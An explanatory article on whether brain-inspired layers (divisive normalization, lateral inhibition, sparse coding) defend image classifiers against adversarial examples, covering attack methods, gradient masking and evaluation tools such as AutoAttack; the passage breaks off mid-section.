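# Divisive normalization, lateral inhibition and sparse coding layers as adversarial defenses

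## What are these layers, and why were they expected to resist adversarial attacks?

Divisive normalization, lateral inhibition and sparse coding are three computations that neuroscientists use to describe how the visual cortex processes an image. In all three, a neuron's response depends partly on how active its neighbours are. Machine learning researchers have built versions of these computations into artificial neural networks, often as a single layer in front of an ordinary image classifier. Some hoped this would make the classifier harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer.

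A layer of this kind can make a classifier more robust by moving inputs further from the decision boundary, so that an attacker has to make a larger change to flip the answer. It can also leave that distance unchanged and only shrink the signal and the disturbance together, or make the gradients that attackers follow unreliable. These outcomes can look much the same in a weak test.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

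Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to an image x with true label y, but that a classifier f does not label y. An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

The attack budget, written ε (epsilon), sets how close the altered image must stay to the original. It is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by up to about 3% of the full range, and using the full budget on every value gives a change with an l2 length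 of about 1.74. An attacker with an l2 budget of 1.74 could instead concentrate the change on a handful of pixels. These norms only approximate visual similarity. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used l-infinity in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and remarked that the field needed fuller measures.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In the terminology of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, and so can compute the gradients of a neural network. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and read the outputs but knows little or nothing else, and a gray-box attacker has knowledge somewhere in between. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it because, as NIST explains, it tests a defense against the worst case. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which the attacker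 designs for the particular defense under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one model, which may be a substitute they built themselves, and tries it on another.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. It repeats three steps:

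1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply it does so.
2. Move the image a small distance α in the direction of steepest increase. Under an l-infinity budget, this means adding or subtracting α at every pixel according to the sign of the gradient.
3. If the image has left the permitted region around the original, project it back to the nearest permitted point. For l-infinity this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its starting value.

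In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Attackers usually start PGD from a random point inside the budget and often run it several times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step version of PGD. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes the largest step the budget allows, to x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Such small moves suffice because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose the loss were a weighted sum of 784 pixels, as many as in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, with weights averaging 0.1 in absolute value. Shifting each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the sum by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. FGSM is the best possible l-infinity attack on a linear function like this one. Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide farther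 from that image. PGD is stronger because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point by running it from 100,000 random starts around individual test images. The runs ended at adversarial images that were far apart but had very similar loss. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better adversarial examples than PGD does. This assumes that the model's gradients help the attacker find adversarial examples. When a model has gradient masking, its gradients are useless for this even though it has many adversarial examples.

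The same paper set out adversarial training, the defense against which others have to measure themselves. The trainer attacks the current model, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats. Formally this is a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the network's weights and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimization is the defender's. In 2017 the resulting network correctly classified 46% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under the strongest white-box attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. Its accuracy under transfer attacks was 64%. Later models have passed both figures, but the gap between them still matters for reading any claim of robustness, because it shows that the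 same network's accuracy can depend on the attacker.

### What the layers borrow from the visual cortex

Neurons that inhibit their neighbours occur at nearly every stage of vision. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) lists the horizontal cells of the retina, the inhibitory interneurons of the lateral geniculate nucleus (the relay between eye and cortex) and connections within nearly all layers of visual cortex. Most of the models relevant here describe primary visual cortex (also called striate cortex or V1), the first cortical area on the route from the eye.

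One starting point was contrast gain control. Contrast is the size of the differences between light and dark in an image relative to its average brightness. It varies widely between scenes, but a neuron has only a limited range of firing rates to signal it. *Contrast gain control in the cat's visual system* (1985) tested whether cells in cat striate cortex centre this limited range on the prevailing contrast. Physiologists adapted the cells to striped patterns, or gratings, of various contrasts, then measured their responses. In most cells, the curve relating response to contrast shifted along the contrast axis.

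Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, turned this kind of adjustment into a general model. Earlier accounts described a simple cell, a V1 neuron that responds to an edge or bar at a certain position and orientation, as a linear filter with its negative outputs cut off. Heeger added mutual inhibition among the cells, which has the effect of normalizing their responses with respect to contrast. The usual form of the equation is:

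Rⱼ = γ · Dⱼⁿ / ( σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ )

In this equation for divisive normalization, Dⱼ is the drive to neuron j, meaning the output of its own filter. The sum in the denominator runs over a group of neurons called the normalization pool. The constant γ sets the overall scale, σ prevents division by zero and determines where responses begin to level off, and the exponent n averages about 2 in V1.

If two neurons have drives of 3 and 4, with n = 2 and σ = γ = 1, the denominator is 1 + 9 + 16 = 26 and the responses are 0.35 and 0.62. Doubling the contrast doubles the drives to 6 and 8, so the denominator becomes 1 + 36 + 64 = 101 and the responses become 0.36 and 0.63. The responses rise by about 3%, and the ratio between them, which carries the information about the pattern, does not change.

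The denominator also accounts for other effects. A grating at right angles to a neuron's preferred orientation may evoke no response on its own, but it weakens the response to a preferred grating shown at the same time because it adds to the pool without adding to the drive. Surround suppression is similar. *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* (2014) describes how V1 neurons sum input over the central part of their receptive field, the patch of the visual field that drives them, but respond less once the stimulus spreads into the surrounding area. Normalization produces this pattern if the pool covers a wider area than the drive.

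Neuroscientists have since applied the equation to smell, hearing, attention and decision-making, and *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* treats it as a canonical computation, one that recurs across brain areas. It is less clear which neighbours belong in the pool. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021) fitted a divisive model to the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images and found that the learned pools depended on orientation, which revised the textbook description. Anyone who builds a normalization layer must also choose which neighbours to include in the pool.

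Sparse coding came out of a different puzzle, namely why simple cells have the receptive fields they have. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), conjectured that a small number of elements from a large set can describe any given natural image. They wrote an image patch as a weighted sum, Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ, of elements φᵢ. The elements now usually go by the name of atoms, and the whole set is the dictionary. A learning algorithm then looked for coefficients aᵢ and atoms that minimize a cost with two parts:

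E = reconstruction error + λ · Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the patch and the weighted sum. The function S penalizes spreading activity over many coefficients more than concentrating it in a few, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the atoms were small, oriented patterns, each selective for a particular scale. They closely resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, even though the objective function did not specify edges or orientations.

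A year later Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, turned to dictionaries with more atoms than the input has dimensions. Atoms in such a dictionary overlap, so two bars at slightly different angles will both match an edge to some degree. Two ordinary linear filters would both respond to the edge, but a sparse code uses only the atoms it needs, so it can represent the edge with the better match and keep the other atom's coefficient at or near zero. Each unit's response is therefore a nonlinear function of the image.

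*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) reports direct measurements of this sparseness in large, dense populations of neurons in awake macaques looking at natural scenes. With half of the maximal response as the threshold, about 0.5% of the neurons were active for a given image, well below what researchers had predicted from earlier single-neuron recordings.

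### A unit whose output depends on its neighbours

In an ordinary classifier, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The result does not depend on the other units in the layer. Paiton and colleagues call such functions pointwise nonlinearities and contrast them with population nonlinearities, in which a unit's output depends on many units in the layer. They count both divisive normalization and sparse coding as population nonlinearities. The table also includes two related mechanisms: inhibition by subtraction, and k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k strongest responses in a layer.

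| Layer | Output of unit j, given its drive Dⱼ | Other units involved |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Dⱼ if positive, otherwise 0 | None |
| Divisive normalization | Dⱼⁿ divided by a constant plus the pooled activity | The normalization pool |
| Subtractive lateral inhibition | Dⱼ minus a weighted sum of neighbouring activity | The inhibiting neighbours |
| k-winners-take-all | Dⱼ if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | The whole layer |
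| Sparse coding | The coefficient aⱼ in the lowest-cost description of the input | Units with overlapping atoms, and through them others |

The difference appears when the input changes in a way that leaves a unit's own weighted sum unchanged. Suppose one unit takes only the first of two input values and a second unit takes only the second. For the input (3, 0), a ReLU gives the first unit an output of 3, and normalization with the constants used above gives 9/10 = 0.9. If the input changes to (3, 4), the first unit's ReLU output is still 3, but its normalized output falls to 9/26, or about 0.35.

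Paiton and colleagues make the point geometrically, using a unit's iso-response surface, which is the set of inputs that produce the same response. In a single pointwise layer, these surfaces are flat because a change at right angles to the unit's weight vector doesn't affect the weighted sum, and the nonlinearity acts only on that sum. With a population nonlinearity, a change is certain to preserve a unit's output only if it is at right angles to every weight vector in the layer. In an overcomplete layer, which has more units than the input has pixels, there is generally no such change, so the surfaces curve. This contrast applies only to single layers, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that stacks of pointwise layers can also produce curved surfaces.

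Engineers used normalization across units long before anyone proposed it as a defense. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace a divisive nonlinearity back to Fukushima's Neocognitron, the forerunner of today's convolutional networks. They list normalization as one of the four basic layers of the classical design, along with convolution, rectification and pooling. AlexNet, the 2012 network whose success on the ImageNet photograph collection revived interest in convolutional networks, divided each unit's output by a term that grew with the activity of units at the same position in neighbouring channels (a channel is the set of units that apply one filter across the image). Its designers wanted accuracy on ordinary photographs, and wrote that this step "implements a form of lateral inhibition inspired by the type found in real neurons" (quoted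 in Vitalab's *AlexNet*, 2017).

### Why researchers expected robustness

Paiton and colleagues argue that networks are fragile in part because engineers build them as a one-way cascade of filters and pointwise nonlinearities. This general hypothesis rests on more specific ones about what divisive normalization, lateral inhibition and sparse coding might each do to an adversarial perturbation.

Divisive normalization was expected to help because it makes a network less sensitive to contrast. Raising the contrast of a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but it increases the drives inside the network. Divisive normalization removes most of this variation before the signal reaches later layers, as in the example where doubling the contrast changed the responses by 3%. If an attacker gains anything by manipulating contrast, the layer should remove that gain. A faint perturbation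 in a busy, high-contrast part of the image should also have less effect, because the activity already there increases the denominator.

Competition between units should favour an image's real content over a barely visible perturbation if the content evokes strong responses in a few units and the perturbation evokes weak responses scattered over many. Under the normalization equation with n = 2, drives of 10 and 1 become responses of 0.98 and 0.01, so a tenfold difference becomes a hundredfold one. The sparseness penalty also favours strong responses because, as Olshausen and Field point out, it reduces weak coefficients by more than strong ones. In a sparse coding network, the units also compete to account for the input, a process known as explaining away. Once one unit has accounted for a feature, it inhibits others whose atoms overlap with its own.

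Sparse coding may also offer protection through its dictionary. The model represents an input s as Φa + e, where Φ is the dictionary, a the list of coefficients and e a remainder of unstructured noise. A classifier on top of the layer receives only a. Dictionary elements, called atoms, that are learned from natural images should fit edges and strokes well and adversarial patterns badly, so most of an adversarial pattern would end up in e and not reach the classifier. An attacker would then have to build the perturbation from edges and strokes, which a person might well notice.

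## How can a layer look robust without being robust?

Researchers usually judge a defense by attacking the network and counting the images it still classifies correctly. A new layer can raise this count by making the attack worse at finding the decision boundary, even if the images are no farther from that boundary than before.

### Rescaling leaves the boundary in place

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the classifier chooses the class with the largest logit. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant α preserves their order, so the classifier gives the same answer as before to every image, including any image an attacker could alter and submit. The rescaled network therefore has the same adversarial examples as the original.

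A short calculation shows how this works out for distances. Let the margin m(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. It is positive when the classifier is right and zero at the boundary. For a small change δ to the image,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ

With an l-infinity budget of ε, the attacker reduces the margin fastest by shifting every pixel by ε against the sign of its gradient. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which is the l1 norm of the gradient. The margin reaches zero when

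ε ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁

For an l2 budget, the l2 norm of the gradient replaces the l1 norm. In either case, multiplying the logits by α multiplies both the margin and its gradient by α, so α cancels.

If a layer inside the network halves everything that passes through it, it halves both the effect of a perturbation and the signal that the perturbation has to overcome. The next layer can undo both by doubling its weights. Neither a small gradient nor a large margin is therefore evidence of robustness on its own. To improve robustness, a layer has to increase the ratio of the margin to the gradient norm. For example, a layer that cut the gradient norm by half and the margin by only a tenth would raise the perturbation budget an attack needs by 80%.

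Even the ratio is only an estimate, because it assumes that the gradient stays the same from the image to the boundary. If the margin is nearly constant around the image and then drops steeply, the local gradient is tiny, so the estimate is far too large.

### How rescaling stops an attack

PGD, the standard white-box attack, normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, this loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is

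∇L = −∇m / (1 + eᵐ)

The loss gradient points in the direction that lowers the margin m, as the attacker wants, but it is shrunk by the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ), the probability of the wrong class. Suppose the image has 784 pixels, the margin is 5, and the margin's gradient averages 0.1 per pixel in absolute value. The table shows the effect of multiplying the logits by 30.

| | Original logits | Logits × 30 |
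|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 150 |
| l1 norm of the margin's gradient | 78.4 | 2,352 |
| Estimated budget needed to fool the network | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Factor in the cross-entropy gradient | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| The same factor in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.0067 | 0 |

The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the second factor to zero. In exact arithmetic the factor's small size would not matter, because PGD under an l-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient. But the sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged. A shift of 6.4% of the brightness range per pixel would still fool the network, and an attacker who divided the logits by 30 before computing the loss would find it.

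Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this failure in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). The network classified 81.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the most common attack, its accuracy was still 79.7%, because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Under a set of different attacks, it fell to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD's estimate of the network's robustness much more accurate. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.2%, so their own test had evidently avoided the problem.

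### The case of the saturated networks

A dispute in 2017 concerned the same numerical problem. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) took inspiration from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Parts of a dendrite behave like switches that are either far below or far above their threshold, so a small change in the input should rarely flip one.

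Nayebi and Ganguli used a training penalty rather than a direct model of dendrites. The penalty pushed units towards the flat parts of their response curves, where a small change in a unit's input has almost no effect on its output. Units in this state are called saturated. A sigmoid unit, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, is saturated when its output is near 0 or 1. A ReLU is saturated when its output is zero.

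They tested the networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using the one-step attack FGSM with an l-infinity budget of 0.25. An ordinarily trained convolutional network classified 5.6% of the attacked images correctly, and one trained on FGSM examples classified 83.8% correctly. The saturated version reached 98.5% without training on any adversarial examples. Two simpler networks, one with sigmoid units and one with ReLUs, did almost as well. Stronger, multi-step attacks also failed in most of the cases tested. In one case, 30 million iterations of Adam, a common gradient-based optimizer, failed to turn a 3 into a 7.

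Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own versions of the two simpler networks, saw the same apparent robustness, and then examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM had not changed those images.

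Brendel and Bethge made the S-shaped curves in the sigmoid network slightly less steep. This barely altered the activations, but it brought the gradients back into a range that the computer could represent. They used these gradients to build adversarial images, then tested them on the unmodified network. In the ReLU network, the final conversion of logits to probabilities was saturated, so they scaled the logits down, as in the example above.

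| Accuracy of saturated networks under FGSM | Sigmoid units | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi and Ganguli's networks | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Brendel and Bethge's networks, ordinary gradients | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| Brendel and Bethge's networks, stabilized gradients | 1.7% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code or test a convolutional network, and they claimed only that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical effect. One of Nayebi and Ganguli's own experiments also suggests that the effect was numerical. To study the geometry of the saturated sigmoid network, they blended images of one digit into images of another, including a 3 into a 7. The network correctly classified the genuine 7 at the end of that path. The attack with Adam had no limit on how far it could change the image, so a solution existed that 30 million iterations had failed to find. The image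 did keep changing during that run, but Adam adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients, so it may have been following little more than rounding errors.

Nayebi and Ganguli also gave an argument for robustness that does not depend on gradients being hard to compute. The saturated networks had a few very large weights and many close to zero. In a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer is the margin divided by the l1 norm of the gradient, and for a weight vector of given length, the l1 norm is smaller when a few entries dominate. In simulations of linear classifiers with random weights, such distributions raised the required perturbation, relative to the strength of the input, by almost 40%, and by 300% when the weights were drawn from a saturated network's distribution. This would be a functional change, but the reproduced networks collapsed under stabilized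 gradients, which suggests that the effect did little for trained networks.

### Other ways in which gradients mislead

Gradients can also fail to guide an attack without being zero. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defenses whose construction causes gradient masking. Some contain steps that have no derivative or an incorrect one. Others use randomness or repeatedly feed their output back in as input.

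The simplest case is a layer whose output jumps when the input changes slightly, as it does when only the k strongest units may respond. The gradient then describes only a tiny neighbourhood of the input, not what lies beyond the next jump. An attacker can instead average the gradient over many randomly noised copies of the image, a method that *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) traces to earlier attacks on such defenses.

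An attacker can also substitute the gradient of a smoother function. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the image through the real layer to get the network's output, but computes the gradient as if the layer were a smooth function with similar outputs. Tramèr and colleagues note that the identity function often works for a front end that cleans up an image. Using it amounts to skipping the layer when computing the gradient. Brendel and Bethge's trick with the sigmoid units followed the same principle.

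When a layer computes its output by repeating an update many times, as sparse coding layers often do, the gradient has to pass back through every repetition. It may shrink or explode on the way, and an attacker who takes a shortcut to compute it may get the wrong direction. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a recent example from Kassis and colleagues. They studied diffusion-based purification, in which a generative model cleans the image in many small random steps before classification, and found that flawed gradients through this process had inflated the reported robustness.

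If a layer adds random noise, each gradient the attacker computes reflects one draw of that noise. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step when they attacked ME-Net, a defense that randomly reconstructs the image before classification. They reduced the accuracy of a version without adversarial training from the originally reported 40.8% to 18.2%.

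### Checks that expose masking

All these remedies require the attacker to know or guess what is wrong with the gradients, but other checks can reveal masking without that knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes many of them in a checklist of mistakes that had invalidated earlier evaluations.

One way to check for gradient masking is to attack the network without using gradients. Some black-box attacks use the network's confidence in each class, and others use only the class it predicts. Both have less information than a white-box attack, so they should succeed less often, on individual images as well as on average. If they succeed more often, Carlini and colleagues regard that as strong evidence of gradient masking. A failed black-box attack doesn't rule out masking, since the attack may have been too weak. Randomness in the network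 defeats most attacks of this kind.

A transfer attack is also useful because it doesn't use the defended network's gradients. The substitute should be undefended but otherwise as similar as possible to the defended network, so when the defense is a front end, the obvious choice is the same classifier without the front end. A good white-box attack should do better than a transfer attack.

Plotting accuracy against the attack budget can reveal a failing attack even with nothing to compare it with. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so if the attack works, accuracy should never rise and should eventually fall to the level of guessing. With an l-infinity budget of 0.5 and pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. If a network still appears to classify many images correctly at that budget, the attack is broken. Carlini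 and colleagues therefore advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image.

Minimum-norm attacks test most directly whether a layer changes the function the network computes. They look for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, instead of fixing a size limit in advance. The Carlini and Wagner attack, for example, maximizes the loss minus λ times the size of the perturbation, and searches for the λ that gives the smallest successful perturbation. If a layer moves images away from the decision boundary, this perturbation should be larger than for the same network without the layer. Rescaling alone doesn't change the true minimum size, though it can still disrupt the search for it.

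A minimum-norm attack, like any attack, gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because a better attack might find a nearer point. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound, and Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the specific images checked.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness, because each new defense required new choices of step size, loss and other settings. They combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack.

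The first two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the recent steps, or if the best result has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss looks for any wrong answer. Rescaling the logits can disable this part.
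2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) is a minimum-norm attack. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface and looks for the nearest point across it. It uses gradients of the logits, so it avoids the shrinking factor in the cross-entropy gradient.
4. Square Attack is a black-box attack. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to a wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

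In its basic form, the DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 8, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(8 − 3)/(8 − 1), or about −0.71. Multiplying the logits by 30 gives 240, 90 and 30, and the loss is −150/210, the same value. The 30 cancels, so neither the loss nor its gradient depends on the scale of the logits. The targeted version has a slightly different formula but the same property. The loss needs at least three classes, but in a two-class problem the attacker can follow the gradient of the margin, which does not contain the vanishing factor.

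AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a network as robust on an image only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein used it to test 49 published networks that don't use randomness. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

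Their results for individual attacks show why the combination helps. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four CIFAR-10 networks under an l-infinity budget of about 8/255. The networks are the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the network of Atzmon and colleagues, one that Pang and colleagues (2020) trained with a replacement for the cross-entropy loss, and one that Chan and colleagues (2020) trained with a constraint on its gradients.

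| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three white-box attacks give very similar results and Square Attack does somewhat worse, as expected when gradients are useful. On Pang and colleagues' network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.5%, while the DLR attack reduced it to zero. In the last row, FAB and Square Attack failed.

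### What AutoAttack can and cannot settle today

AutoAttack is still the usual test. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, call it the "community-standard ensemble attack", and according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Some researchers still use weaker tests. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 image classifiers using FGSM and PGD, and reached very similar conclusions with AutoAttack. This agreement is reassuring for broad comparisons of standard architectures, but the networks in the table above show that it would mean little for an unusual one.

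Researchers sometimes treat a good AutoAttack score as evidence against gradient masking. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, argue that masking is unlikely to have inflated their results because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. This argument is plausible for their method, which is a form of adversarial training. It is weaker for a layer that disrupts gradients by design, because Square Attack may then be the only part of AutoAttack that works, and its 5,000 queries may not be enough. On a k-winners-take-all network, Croce and Hein measured 18.5% robust accuracy with AutoAttack and 8.0% with a longer run of Square Attack alone on a smaller sample of images.

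Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to other features of AutoAttack. It measures accuracy at a single budget, although one network may be more accurate at a small budget and another at a large one. It also doesn't show how close its result is to the worst case, and users cannot trade evaluation accuracy for computing time. Scionis and colleagues assembled sets of minimum-norm attacks that trace the whole curve of accuracy against budget. They tested these sets on 13 networks that they had not used to choose the attacks. The largest sets matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under the l1 norm, on 12 under l2 and on 10 under l-infinity.

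When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, rankings changed considerably, with 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moving by at least five places under l2. The differences in attack strength were smaller. Under l-infinity, AutoAttack reached more than 98% of the best score from all their attacks combined on each of the 13 networks. But all of the networks had been adversarially trained, so this is weak evidence of how close AutoAttack comes on a network with an unfamiliar layer. *Auto-ART* cites a finding by Li and colleagues that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings.

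Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defense should pass. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues showed why a defense needs further testing. They examined 13 defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had already been tested with attacks that their designers considered adaptive. Most of the successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but no single strategy worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Several designers had also combined their defense with adversarial training, expecting the benefits to add up, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because masking had weakened the attack used to generate the training examples.

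## Does divisive normalization make a network less sensitive?

Divisive normalization makes a network much less sensitive to changes in contrast. For other perturbations, dividing a group of units by a common factor only rescales the signal and the perturbation together. The division can still contribute to a defense if something else in the network uses it, such as a threshold or a different set of learned weights.

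### What division does to a perturbation

Let y be the list of drives to a group of units that all share one normalization pool:

z = y / s, where s = √(σ² + |y|²)

Here |y| is the Euclidean length of y. Squaring each entry of z gives Heeger's equation with an exponent of 2 and γ = 1.

Now add a small perturbation u to the drives. It changes the numerator, and it also changes s if it makes y longer or shorter. To a first approximation,

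change in z ≈ u/s − y(y · u)/s³

If u is perpendicular to y, the product y · u is zero and the layer multiplies both the perturbation and the signal by 1/s, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the signal. If u points along y, the two terms nearly cancel and the layer multiplies the perturbation by σ²/s³, which is much smaller than 1/s when the drives are large compared with σ.

If y = (3, 4) and σ = 1, the signal has length 5, s is √26 (about 5.1), and the output has length 0.98. The table shows two perturbations, each 10% as long as the signal.

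| Perturbation | Length before | Length after | Share of the signal before | Share of the signal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to y: (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.098 | 10% | 10% |
| Along y: (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.004 | 10% | 0.4% |

A perturbation along y scales all the drives by the same factor, as a change in contrast does, and the layer removes nearly all of it.

Making a network less sensitive to contrast does little to hinder an attacker. A convolutional layer with 64 filters has 64 drives at each position in the image, and only one of the 64 directions in which they can change is a change in contrast. On average, a random perturbation of the drives has 1/64 of its squared length in that direction. A change in contrast is also of little use to an attacker who wants the network to give a different answer.

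The result is exact for a linear classifier with no constant term. Such a classifier gives each class the score w · z, where w is the class's weight vector, and this score equals (w · y)/s. Since s is positive and the same for every class, dividing by it rescales all the scores equally, so the adversarial examples stay the same.

The squaring in Heeger's equation doesn't help against perturbations at right angles to y either. The equation turns the drives (3, 4) into responses of 0.35 and 0.62, and the perturbed drives (2.6, 4.3) into 0.26 and 0.70, so a change of 10% in the drives becomes a change of 18% in the responses. The two responses are still equal when the two drives are equal.

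### How division can move the decision boundary

Adding a threshold after the division changes this result. If a unit passes on its output only when z exceeds 0.1, its drive must exceed 0.1 × s, so the threshold on the drive rises with the activity of the pool. With σ = 1, the layer blocks a perturbation that produces a drive of 0.5 next to a unit with a drive of 10, because the perturbation's drive would need to reach about 1.0. The same perturbation passes next to a silent unit, where a drive of 0.11 is enough. A constant term in the next layer's weighted sum has a similar effect, because it sets a level that the normalized signal has to reach.

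Unequal pools also change more than the scale. Suppose the first unit in the example divides by the activity of both units, but the second divides only by its own. The outputs for (3, 4) are then 0.59 and 0.97, and the perturbation at right angles to y shrinks from 10% of the signal to about 7%. But lowering the second unit's drive from 4 to 3 now changes its output by only 2%. This insensitivity protects a classifier, unless the classifier needs to know the strength of the second feature, in which case it does harm.

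Finally, division affects what a network learns. Training with a normalization layer may lead to weights with a better ratio of margin to gradient, even if adding the layer to a trained network would do nothing. To measure the layer's effect, researchers therefore have to retrain the network without it, and the result depends on what they put in its place.

### Weak inputs get the largest amplification

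The factor 1/s is largest where the drives are weakest, and it reaches 1/σ when they are zero. If σ is small, the layer can turn a faint perturbation into a strong response.

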